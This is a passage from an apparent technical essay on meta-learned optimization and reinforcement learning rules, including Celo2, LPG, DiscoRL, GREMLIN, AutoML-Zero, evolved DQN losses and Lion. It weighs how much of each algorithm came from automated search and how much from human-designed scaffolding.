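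The results also depend on whether optimizers are compared by number of steps or by running time. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that Muon and SOAP reached final losses 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps. But each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP, so their advantage was much smaller for equal running time. Celo2 also spends extra time on orthogonalization, so comparing it by number of steps could overstate its advantage too.

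The small leads reported for Celo2 and ELO need independent tests, since careful tests can shrink a claimed doubling of speed to 10–20%. VeLO was independently tested within about a year, and some of its main claims did not hold up. The comparisons with AdamW are also a poor measure of how much the outer loop contributes, because Muon's orthogonalization beats AdamW without any learned network.

### Where the savings came from

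The search itself did become more efficient. VeLO's outer loop had to complete whole training runs for each update, while Celo2's updates after every 50 steps, or 40 times in a run of 2,000 steps. Random rescaling also lets four small tasks partly substitute for a large collection. But the search was also easier for Celo2, because its outer loop didn't have to learn step sizes or a schedule.

Huang and colleagues' older learned optimizer helps separate these explanations. They meta-trained it on the same four tasks as Celo2, also with random rescaling, persistent evolution strategies and 100,000 updates. Its network has about 2,400 weights, several times as many as Celo2's, but it reached only 32% on the vision transformer, compared with 76% for Celo2. Both used the more efficient search, so most of that gap must come from the design of the rule, including the lines people wrote around the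 network.

With ELO, the older optimizer rose to 75% without any change to its form, so a better outer loop can evidently make up for much of the missing structure. However, ELO's outer loop also used human design in another form, through examples from Adam. On a small language model, imitation alone improved results substantially, and resuming from saved states improved them further. The gain from resuming is better evidence for search because it required no additional expert.

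Researchers can also build structure into the learned network itself. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. In *GradMetaNet*, Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) designed an architecture that respects this symmetry, so the outer loop doesn't have to discover it. Their network also receives the slopes from each training example, not just their average. Slopes of 1 and −1 have the same average as two slopes of 0, but only the first pair shows that the examples disagree. Gelberg and colleagues prove that some useful calculations are impossible from the average alone. Learned optimizers that include their architecture needed up to 4.63 times fewer steps than Adam and up to 1.78 times fewer than other learned baselines.

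Most of the fall in meta-training computation therefore seems to come from people narrowing the outer loop's job, with a smaller contribution from better search. Celo2 fits Byrnes's view that outer loops are good at finding settings within a family of algorithms, although its outer loop sets a few hundred weights, many more values than a single learning rate. The main gap in the evidence is scale. Nobody has reported meta-training a Celo2-like design with anything near VeLO's computation, and Huang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to try large-scale meta-training, which they consider crucial for broader generalization. If such a run produced an optimizer that clearly beat Muon on large models, with the human-written lines unchanged, the difference would be due to the outer loop.

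## Experiments with learned reinforcement learning rules

A learned optimizer uses the gradient of an error that people have already defined. In image classification or language modelling, the error is easy to define because every example comes with a right answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them. A learning rule therefore also has to determine which actions deserve credit and what the agent should learn to predict, which leaves more for an outer loop to design.

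### Values and bootstrapping

Most hand-designed methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. A discount factor γ usually shrinks each reward for every step of delay. Suppose an agent walks through three rooms and gets a reward of 1 for leaving the third. With γ = 0.9, the rooms have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

The agent could learn these values by waiting for the reward each time and working backwards. It can also bootstrap, which means using one of its own estimates as part of the target for another. Temporal-difference learning does this:

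V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state and r is the reward for the step between them. Once the estimate for the third room is right, a single step from the second room to the third gives the correct target of 0.9 for the second, even if the agent never goes on to the exit. In actor-critic methods such as A2C, the agent also has a policy, which sets the probability of each action. The method makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value function predicted.

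### Learned Policy Gradient

Earlier searches for reinforcement learning rules had kept the human-designed value function. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) removed it to test whether an outer loop would produce a substitute. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), trains agents that output a policy π and a list y of 30 numbers that add up to 1. The researchers assigned no meaning to y.

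LPG is an LSTM that reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards. At each step it takes in the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y for the current and next states. It returns a number π̂ and a list ŷ, and the agent's parameters θ move in the direction

Δθ ∝ π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇D(y ‖ ŷ)

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second pulls y towards ŷ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is a constant. LPG never receives the agent's observations or which action the agent chose, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

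At first, y has no effect on what the agent does. It becomes useful only if LPG trains the agent to predict something worthwhile and also uses the predictions to compute π̂. The outer loop has to discover both together, which makes the search hard. Removing any one of several stabilising measures that the researchers had designed made meta-training unstable.

The outer loop used 15 toy environments: ten grid worlds in which agents collect objects, and five chains of states in which the first move determines a reward at the end. With 960 agents learning in parallel, meta-training took about ten billion steps and 24 hours on a 16-core TPU. To save memory, the researchers used truncated unrolls, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) also describes. Each meta-gradient covered only five updates, while a typical grid-world lifetime of three million steps contains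 about 2,300 updates.

LPG beat A2C on most of the toy environments, although the outer loop had used A2C to estimate the meta-gradients. A variant that replaced y with a conventional value function, so that the outer loop only had to learn how to update the policy, did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C. On these tasks, letting the outer loop choose what to predict worked better than specifying a value function.

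The search still arrived at something close to a standard value function. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to predict the true values of states from y, and tested it on new grid worlds. It did almost as well as a network given temporal-difference estimates instead. LPG had produced y with a discount factor of 0.995, but y also contained the values for discount factors down to 0.9, which a conventional value estimate doesn't provide. Two randomly initialised versions of y also converged to nearly the same numbers, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

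The researchers then used LPG to train agents on 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in its meta-training. The agents outscored humans on 14 of them. LPG beat A2C on a few games but did worse overall. Its Atari results improved as the researchers added toy environments to meta-training, and the chains with delayed rewards helped a lot.

As with Celo2, people provided some guidance for this transfer by running a second outer loop around the automated one. The researchers chose the best version of the rule by its results on Breakout and Boxing, two of the 57 games, and chose the agents' learning rates by hand. They also added a correction for Atari that subtracts a learned baseline from π̂, which improved scores slightly.

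Oh and colleagues thought that a larger set of environments might produce a general-purpose rule. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) kept LPG's update rule and had a program choose the grid worlds, favouring those where the learned rule performed worse than a reference algorithm. DeepMind, where LPG had been developed, went on to use much harder environments and far more computation.

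### How DiscoRL works

In October 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published the result in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their method, DiscoRL, gives back the value function that LPG had removed, but keeps outputs without a fixed meaning next to it:

| Agent's output | Depends on | Meaning | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | Observation | Probabilities of the actions | Meta-network |
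| y | Observation | None fixed | Meta-network |
| z | Observation and action | None fixed | Meta-network |
| q | Observation and action | Future reward after the action | Human-written formula |
| p | Observation and action | Policy at the next step | The agent's own next policy |

The meta-network plays the role of the LSTM in LPG. It reads backwards through a stretch of rewards, episode endings, policies and predictions, then returns the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ. It also has a memory of the agent's whole lifetime. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports that in the released version, a recurrent network with 256 units processes each stretch, and another with 128 units carries its state from one update to the next.

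The agent then reduces the loss

L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + D(q̂, q) + D(p̂, p)

averaged over its recent experience, where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two actions, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the meta-network returns targets of 0.7 and 0.3. The slope of the loss with respect to the first action's score (the number that the agent converts into a probability) is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so a downhill step raises that score. The agent treats the targets as fixed and doesn't differentiate through them. Temporal-difference learning treats its targets in the same way, so the search space includes rules of that kind.

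To improve the meta-network's weights φ, the computer takes an agent through 20 updates, from θ₀ to θ₂₀, and applies the chain rule:

meta-gradient = (effect of φ on θ₂₀) × (effect of θ₂₀ on the agent's reward)

The first factor comes from differentiating back through the updates. The second must be estimated, because the computer can't differentiate through a video game. As in LPG, the outer loop estimates it using an actor-critic method with its own value function, which the finished rule doesn't use.

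Hundreds of agents learn in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment, and the outer loop combines their meta-gradients. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) gives the agents' lifetimes as 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, after which new agents replace them. At any moment, some agents are early in training and others are near the end. Each meta-gradient covers only 20 updates, but the combined meta-gradients cover both early and late learning, much as ELO's saved states did for learned optimizers.

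Even 20 updates require a lot of memory for agents with large networks. Oh and colleagues reduced memory use by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, using lower-precision numbers, and moving parameters out of the chips' memory when they weren't in use.

### What the rule achieved

The first rule, Disco57, was meta-trained on the 57 Atari games. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, then average the middle half of the results to limit the effect of extreme scores. On this measure Disco57 scored 13.86, higher than all the existing rules in the comparison, including MuZero, a human-designed method from DeepMind that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

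Disco57's Atari score is closer to a training score than a test score, because the outer loop had trained on the same games. The hand-designed methods had a similar but less direct advantage, since people have been developing algorithms on Atari for over a decade. Results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Disco57 beat both MuZero and PPO, a popular actor-critic method, on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels. On the dungeon game NetHack, its score would have placed third in a 2021 competition, even though it didn't have the game-specific knowledge that the top entrants had built in.

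The researchers trained a second rule, Disco103, on the 57 Atari games plus ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better elsewhere. ProcGen and DMLab-30 were no longer independent tests, but Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban still were. Disco103 reached human-level scores on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

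According to Oh and colleagues, the discovered rules also work for agents that have many more parameters and train on much more data than those used in meta-training. Performance improved as the set of training environments became larger and more varied, at least up to about a hundred environments, which fits the hope expressed in the LPG paper.

### "3 experiments" per game

Disco57 used 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 66,000 and 123,000 core-hours. LPG used 384 core-hours on an older chip. A TPUv3 chip has two cores, so Disco57 used about 33,000 chip-hours, roughly 1% of VeLO's total, though VeLO ran on different chips.

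Oh and colleagues report that the outer loop found its best Disco57 rule after about 600 million steps per game. A standard Atari experiment lasts 200 million steps, so they describe this as just "3 experiments" per game and suggest that the search is more efficient than discovery by hand. The arithmetic is right for environment steps, since Gaspard's total of 34.2 billion equals three standard runs on each of the 57 games.

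But the number of steps understates the work involved. Each step takes more computation than one in an ordinary experiment, because the computer also has to differentiate back through the updates. The figure also covers only the successful run, up to the point where it produced its best rule, and leaves out failed designs, the tuning of the outer loop and the engineering that made the meta-gradients practical to compute. Counting a human researcher's work the same way would mean ignoring everything before the final experiments.

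The figure better shows how much a search can learn from a given amount of experience. Three complete runs on 57 games produce 171 scores, which provide at most 171 bits if each score is reduced to a yes-or-no answer. In the same number of steps, DiscoRL's outer loop repeatedly computed a gradient for every weight of the meta-network. This is the clearest practical example of why the low count in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* doesn't apply to every outer loop.

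If the same ratio held for a learner that needs a month per lifetime, discovery would take three months of experience per environment, not the decades Byrnes imagined. Nobody knows whether it would hold. The method depends on 20 updates being enough to show whether a change improves the rule. They are evidently enough for Atari, but they might not be enough to reveal benefits that appear only after weeks.

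### Dividing the credit for DiscoRL

Oh and colleagues repeated the discovery process with parts removed or replaced, then compared the resulting rules on Atari. They meta-trained each version separately, so the outer loop could compensate for whatever was missing.

A version without the value function q, a human idea from decades ago, did worse than the full method. In principle, y and z could have replaced q, since LPG had found a substitute for values in grid worlds, but on Atari the outer loop didn't find a full replacement. Perhaps values are harder to discover when the agent has to learn from images, or perhaps the search needed to run longer.

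Another version kept q but had no y or z, so the outer loop could only learn how to change the policy. This version also did worse. The discovered predictions therefore contribute something that the human-designed value function doesn't.

A third version used 57 grid worlds instead of the 57 Atari games. The search space and method were the same, but the resulting rule performed worse on Atari. DiscoRL's performance therefore depends partly on the games, which people designed to be challenging and varied for human players. LPG's transfer from toy tasks shows that such tasks can produce a working rule, but at this scale they did not produce a leading one.

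People supplied a good deal more:

- They chose the interface, including what the meta-network reads, which targets it returns and when the program calls it.
- They chose Retrace, a human-designed method, to compute the targets for q. It corrects for the fact that much of an agent's stored experience comes from older versions of its policy.
- They chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance between outputs and targets.
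- They chose Adam as the agents' optimizer.

Humans designed even the way q represents numbers. The program first compresses each value x with the formula sgn(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x, so 1,000 becomes about 31.6. It then represents the result as probabilities over 601 points between −300 and 300.

By the grades of contribution described earlier, DiscoRL composed a new rule inside an interface that people fixed. Whether it also found a new principle depends on what y and z mean. Oh and colleagues report that y and z predict events such as large rewards. DiscoRL doesn't fully meet Byrnes's criterion, because its builders know several reasons why it learns. They designed agents whose outputs move towards targets, and one of those targets is a conventional estimate of future reward. However, a black-box rule found by the search computes the other targets.

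### When the task changes

DeepMind released the code and weights of Disco103, so others could test the rule. Three preprints from 2026 report such tests, each by one or two authors with small computing budgets. Their results are more tentative than those in *Nature*, but they cover situations that the original benchmarks don't.

Luo mostly used tiny games. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. After 87,000 steps the controls reversed, so that left became right, and the agent trained for another 87,000. Luo compared Disco103 with DQN, a human-designed method that learns action values from a buffer of past experience. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, Disco103's average score after the change was 0.52 higher than DQN's.

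Most of this difference came from the buffer. DQN's buffer held 100,000 steps, so it was still full of experience with the old controls for a long time after the change, while Disco103's held 28,672. When Luo gave DQN a buffer of that size, DQN led by 0.09. When Luo emptied DQN's buffer at the moment of the change, DQN led by 0.32, though this comparison favours DQN because an agent wouldn't normally be told that the rules have changed. In another test, where the reward moved but the controls stayed the same, Disco103 kept a small lead of 0.07 with buffers of equal size.

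Results on other tasks were also mixed. In a simplified version of Breakout, Disco103 recovered well from reversed controls. Its score was 9.8 before the reversal and 8.8 at the end of training, whereas A2C and PPO ended at 5.2 and 5.3. In DeepSea, which tests whether an agent can find a reward behind a long series of correct moves, Disco103 got no further than A2C or DQN.

Luo also multiplied all the rewards in Catch by constants from 0.001 to 1,000. This doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can disrupt a learning rule. Disco103 scored at least 0.8 over the whole range. When Luo kept resetting its lifetime memory to zero, it reached that score only with constants from 1 to 1,000. The memory therefore helps agents learn from very small rewards, and this ability came from the learned part of the rule. The exact range is uncertain because, in a second set of runs on different hardware,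 the unmodified rule averaged only 0.68 with the smallest rewards.

Another experiment suggests that the memory adapts to the size of the rewards. Luo took the memory of an agent trained with the largest rewards and gave it to a new agent that received the smallest. The new agent scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo held it fixed. With a fixed memory from an agent trained with equally small rewards, the score was 0.93.

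The released rule, Disco103, doesn't work in every set-up. Luo ran it 30 times on the full Atari version of Pong, and no agent scored even two points better than it had before training. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to test images. Pong was one of the games used to discover the rule, so the failure probably came from Luo's choice of network or settings, or from the short training. People still have to build a suitable agent around the rule.

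### Learning next to other learners

Disco103 was learned in single-agent environments. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested it with partners that were also learning, so each agent's progress changed the task for its partners. On three simple tasks, Disco103 scored lower than MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, in all 24 pairs of runs.

In a navigation task, Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after 1.05 million, with an average reward of 1.83 to MAPPO's 1.74. Luo and Li present this as a reversal of the ranking, but MAPPO's teams completed the task more often. A team completes the task when all its agents are at their goals at the same time, which MAPPO's teams did in 95% of cases and Disco103's in 68%. With unfamiliar partners, the rates were 95% and 46%. Disco103's agents had apparently learned to collect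 reward by staying near the goals without reliably reaching them together.

In Overcooked, where two cooks have to deliver soup from a cramped kitchen, Disco103 did better than MAPPO with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but averaged only 3.0 with ten unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 averaged 10.0 with the same ten. MAPPO's agents also collided with or blocked unfamiliar partners more than twice as often as Disco103's. But neither method's agents learned to be good partners in general. Training lowered MAPPO's score with unfamiliar partners by 9.8 points, and the reported difference between the methods implies that it lowered Disco103's by about 3.4. Some of these partners were competent scripted cooks, so the untrained agents may have scored higher because they got in the way less.

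### Discovery from random environments

If the quality of a discovered rule depends on the environments used to discover it, people may have to keep designing new environments. Gaspard tested whether random neural networks could provide them instead. In each environment, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and a randomly generated network computes the next state. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent picks the same action as a random strategy, and the other half is a random score for the next state.

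Many random games would be useless for training, so Gaspard kept only those in which a version of DQN did better than simple patterns, such as repeating one action. He then meta-trained a rule called GREMLIN on 16 of them, starting from random weights and following DiscoRL's method with smaller agents. The run took 616 GPU-hours and 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57.

GREMLIN did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games. These were the 16 training games, four other random ones and six designed by people. On the four new random games, it closed on average 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Results were weaker on the six human-designed games, where Gaspard trained five agents per method for four million steps each. For the Atari games, the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of images. Higher scores are better:

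| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Individual agents' results varied widely around the averages. On Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents came close to DQN's performance, while the other two did far worse than agents with the untrained rule.

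On this small budget, Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games in the table. On Breakout it did hardly better than the untrained rule, even though its meta-training had included that game. Four million steps is at most a fifth of an agent's lifetime in DiscoRL's meta-training, where the agents also had larger networks and learned from images. Together with the Pong result, this suggests that the scores in *Nature* depend on using Disco103 with agents and training lengths similar to, or larger than, those used to discover it.

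GREMLIN's environments reduced the human work but didn't remove it. Gaspard designed the family of games, their reward structure and the screening. The screening used DQN, a human-designed algorithm, so it may have favoured games that suit DQN. The games also last only 128 steps and give a reward at every step, so they provide little practice with distant consequences. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up enough momentum to reach the goal. GREMLIN's agents almost never reached it within 500,000 steps, though four out of five learned to by four million. There was only one discovery run and no comparison of different generators, so it isn't clear whether the rule mainly needed better environments or more meta-training.

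## Experiments with evolving readable programs

LPG, DiscoRL and GREMLIN all store their rules as network weights, which are hard to read. In an older line of work, the outer loop searches for a formula or a short program instead. The best-known experiments of this kind came from Google between 2020 and 2023. Their results are readable, so people can more easily see what the search added to what people had supplied.

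### How programs evolve

We can draw any formula as a tree. For gradient descent, w − αg, the top of the tree is a subtraction, with w on one branch and the product of α and g on the other. A mutation is a small random change to such a tree, like swapping one operation for another or giving it a different input. For example, replacing g with a running average of past slopes turns gradient descent into a form of momentum.

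The Google searches all used a method called regularized evolution, which keeps a population of programs. In each cycle, it picks a few of them at random, copies the one with the best score, mutates the copy and adds it to the population. Then it removes the oldest program, whatever its score. A program that scored well by luck therefore disappears eventually, and its line continues only if its descendants score well too.

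Some good programs are several mutations away from any other good program. For example, to turn gradient descent into the secant method, a search has to add two subtractions and a division, then use the result in place of α. The first three changes have no effect on the output until the fourth is made. The searches therefore let programs contain operations that don't affect the output, since a later mutation may use their results.

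Most mutations are useless or harmful, and training a network with every candidate would take far too long. The search software first discards invalid programs. It then runs each remaining candidate briefly on a few fixed inputs. If the outputs match those of an earlier candidate, the two programs almost certainly do the same thing, and the new one gets the old one's score. The software can also set a hurdle, a minimum score that a candidate must reach on an easy or short test before it gets any more training.

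### When random search does as well

Selection only helps if good designs are hard to find by chance, and in architecture search they often weren't. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew architectures at random and stopped training the weak ones early. On a standard text-prediction task, this reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), compared with the 56.3 published for ENAS, a leading search method. In classifying small photographs, its error rate was 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS.

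DARTS, another leading method, still beat this baseline with about the same computation. But when Li and Talwalkar let all the random candidates share one set of weights, random search set a new record on the text task and came close to DARTS on the photographs.

The search space for the text task consisted of small recurrent cells with eight nodes. If each node applies one of four functions to the output of an earlier node, there are about 2.6 billion possible cells. A random search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so good ones must be common. People had chosen the functions and decided how to build a full network around the cell, so they had done most of the design before the search began. This weakens one of Clune's main pieces of evidence, the record results of architecture search. Those networks were real improvements, but the search may have contributed little to their quality.

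### Starting from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wanted people to supply as little of the design as possible. They gave the search 65 operations that students learn before calculus, such as addition, sines, matrix multiplication, averages and random numbers. None of them computes a derivative. Each candidate program has three lists of instructions. Setup runs once at the start, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn runs after each training example, when the program can also use the right answer. In the main experiments, all three lists started empty.

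Good programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10¹², even for a trivial task. When Real and colleagues fixed the programs' length and allowed only the necessary operations, random search still found an acceptable algorithm for fitting a straight line only once in ten million attempts. Evolution was five times as efficient on that problem, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder.

In their most striking result, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working backwards from an error to its slope with respect to each weight. The tasks were to imitate "teacher" networks with random weights. When the search used only one teacher, it wrote that teacher's weights into the program as constants. With up to 100 different teachers, constants no longer worked, and the search found code that learned the weights. However, the search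 could use only the operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, with three for Setup, three for Predict and eight for Learn.

The main experiments dropped that restriction and allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn. The tasks were to tell apart two kinds of small photographs or handwritten digits, shrunk to at most 256 numbers per image. Each experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. A core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second, including those it rejected early, so the total per experiment would be 9 to 43 trillion. The true number was probably lower, because those speeds require very small tasks.

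In 13 of 20 experiments, the result beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. The best algorithm reached 84.1% on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model. It also did better than both on three other sets of images. Real and colleagues identified four useful features by removing them one at a time:

| Feature of the evolved algorithm | Accuracy lost without it (percentage points) |
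|---|---|
| Adds up the weights from all training steps and predicts with the total | 4.11 |
| Multiplies inputs with each other | 1.46 |
| Rescales every gradient to the same length | 1.20 |
| Adds noise to the input | 0.16 |

Researchers already knew close relatives of all four. A two-layer network was also a very weak baseline by 2020, and the search space couldn't express convolution or several other techniques that modern image networks need. The experiment shows that evolution can build a working learning algorithm from very little, but the algorithm it built was decades behind those people had designed.

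People also had to edit some of the evolved programs after the search. These programs used the length of a vector as their learning rate, because it happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On larger images, that length changed and performance collapsed. The researchers found such lines by hand and replaced them with tunable constants.

In further experiments, Real and colleagues started from the rediscovered network and changed the tasks. When training was short, a learning rate that shrinks over time evolved in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times as long. With ten classes of images instead of two, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate using the average of the network's weights, which never happened with two classes. The researchers could read this code but didn't know why it helped, so even readable code can be hard to understand, as the example of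 Rule 110 suggested.

### Evolving a loss function

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a much smaller part of a learning algorithm. Their agents used a network Q(s, a) to estimate the future reward after taking action a in state s, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. The outer loop chose only the loss that this network minimised. In DQN, that loss is the squared temporal-difference error:

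L = δ², where δ = Q(s, a) − Y and Y = r + γ max Q′(s′, a′)

Y is the target, Q′ is an older copy of the network, and the maximum is over the next actions a′.

The search represented each loss as a graph with up to 20 operations, chosen from a set of 26 that included arithmetic, logarithms, picking the largest item in a list and running a neural network. Every input and output had a type, such as "state" or "number", which ruled out meaningless combinations. A search took about 72 hours on 300 processors and evaluated around 20,000 programs. Roughly 70% of the candidates were duplicates, and a preliminary test, balancing a pole on a cart, eliminated about 40% of the rest, so fewer than one in five got the full training.

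The search started from random graphs and found exactly the DQN loss when it scored candidates on the pole task and a simulated moon landing. When it scored them only on the pole task, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ.

Co-Reyes and colleagues then started the search from DQN instead, which raised the final training score by 40% on a set of five environments. Two of the resulting losses did well on new tasks. The simpler one is DQNReg:

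L = δ² + 0.1 × Q(s, a)

The second term pulls every estimate down. The slope of this loss is zero at δ = −0.05, so each estimate settles 0.05 below its target. Targets include the estimates for later states, so the shortfalls build up. In the earlier example with three rooms, the values would settle at about 0.67, 0.805 and 0.95 instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

Low estimates can help because DQN's estimates tend to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but the estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The larger of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four, so the maximum in the target averages 0.5 instead of 0. DQNReg counteracts this bias but overcorrects, and its estimates didn't converge to the true values.

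The other loss, DQNClipped, is more complicated:

L = max[Q(s, a), δ² + Y] + max[δ, γ(max Q′(s′, a′))²]

When the estimate Q is above its target by less than 1, the first term equals Q. The ordinary loss pushes Q down less strongly as the overestimate shrinks, but this term pushes it down with constant strength. For most of training, DQNClipped behaved like DQN about 95% of the time. It differed from DQN more often at the start, when overestimates are common.

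Garau Luis (2020), in *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs*, reports that DQNReg beat both DQN and its later variant, double DQN, in 15 of 16 small environments. It also outscored the published results of DQN, double DQN and PPO on four Atari games, although the search had never used images. On Road Runner it scored 65,516, compared with 44,127 for the best of the other three. But four games out of dozens are a small sample, and comparing against scores copied from other papers is less reliable than running all the methods in the same set-up.

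### Did evolution invent temporal-difference learning?

In the comments under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a critic asked why this wasn't a case of evolutionary search inventing temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered partly by comparing 104 bits with thousands of human-written lines, and also said that the researchers had made sure their search space contained the method. He saw only a search for settings ("well, a tree of operations") in a family of algorithms that people had mostly designed. He added that the researchers could easily write the loss down and explain why it made sense, whereas a trained image classifier recognises a fish by multiplying pixels with giant matrices from which he learns nothing.

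The critic is right that the search did more than choose from a list of ready-made rules. The language had no operation for temporal-difference learning, and the DQN loss takes seven operations. Seven random choices from the 26 operations would match a particular sequence about once in eight billion attempts, even before choosing the inputs. The real odds were better because many different graphs compute the same loss, but the search still had to assemble the formula from parts, which counts as composing a rule under the grades of contribution described earlier.

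But "invented" is too strong, because the human-written scaffold already contained much of the idea. It kept an older copy of the network, whose main use is to provide targets for the newer one, and supplied the next state and the discount factor as inputs. A team that had never thought of bootstrapping would have had little reason to include them. Garau Luis points out that the same language can express DQN and double DQN, but has limitations for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The language was therefore better suited to the kind of algorithm its designers had in mind.

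Byrnes's estimate of 104 bits looks a little low as an upper limit, because choosing one of 26 operations for each of 20 places already takes 94 bits, and choosing the inputs adds more. But a higher limit doesn't weaken his argument, because the search contributed far fewer bits to DQNReg. It added two operations to DQN, one that takes a tenth of Q and one that adds the result to the loss. Choosing both operations and their inputs takes roughly 20 bits.

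His point about readability needs qualification. In ten repeats of a similar search, four runs reached the top score. Two found DQNReg, and the other two found algorithms that Co-Reyes and colleagues describe as less interpretable. The search didn't favour readable results, so the formula looks neat partly because people chose which results to present.

The critic had also mentioned AutoML-Zero, which is a better counterexample to the argument about thousands of lines. The code that runs and scores an AutoML-Zero candidate fits on less than a page. In the experiment that rediscovered backpropagation, the search chose each of nine learning instructions from 1,608 possibilities and each of three prediction instructions from 896, so specifying all twelve takes about 125 bits. Byrnes's estimate for the loss function is about the same, but these bits describe nearly a whole learning algorithm.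 The length of a description therefore doesn't show how much of the design it covers. So far, though, the searches with the least surrounding code have produced the weakest algorithms.

A successor to the loss-function search used a wider language. According to *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022), its graphs of 60 nodes allow about 10³⁰⁰ combinations, so specifying one takes roughly 1,000 bits. The search could start from soft actor-critic, a strong hand-designed method. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the search improved soft actor-critic's performance and generalization on three simulated control tasks.

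### Lion

The most successful product of these searches is the optimizer Lion. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found it with a search that started from AdamW, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. The search could combine 45 mathematical functions and, unlike earlier searches for optimizers, change how a program used its two memory variables. They tested each candidate by training a small model with it for at most 20 minutes on one chip.

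A single search ran on 100 chips for about 72 hours. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000, because nearly 90% duplicated earlier ones. Including repeats and restarts, the searches used about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth as many as VeLO, though on different chips.

Good optimizers were rare in this space too. The best of two million random programs was far worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that could only tune AdamW's constants, even when that search had four times as much computation. The improvement therefore came from changing the structure of the formula as well as its constants.

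The bigger difficulty was meta-generalization, because the search used small tasks and the final tasks could be over 10,000 times larger. In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on a task about 500 times larger had started to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger and larger tasks and dropped those that no longer beat the baseline.

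The program that survived was still cluttered, and people simplified it by hand:

| In the evolved program | What people did |
|---|---|
| Limits the size of each slope, then takes its arcsine | Removed both steps, which made no difference to quality |
| Divides a number by the square root of its own square | Replaced this with the number's sign |
| Updates its memory in two steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Combined them into one running average with the constant 0.99 |
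| Takes the hyperbolic cosine of the update | Removed it, because the next training step overwrites the result |

The third simplification changed the algorithm slightly. Multiplying the two evolved constants gives 0.997, which averages over about 330 steps, whereas 0.99 averages over about 100. So even the final constants owe something to human judgement. The finished optimizer, with g for the slope and m for the running average, is:

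u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

w ← w − α(u + λw)

The term λw is ordinary weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights. Apart from that, every weight moves by exactly α at each step, up or down. Adam takes larger steps for a weight with a steady slope than for one whose slope keeps changing sign. Lion moves both by the same amount per step, though the second only goes back and forth. Lion stores one running average instead of Adam's two, so it needs less memory.

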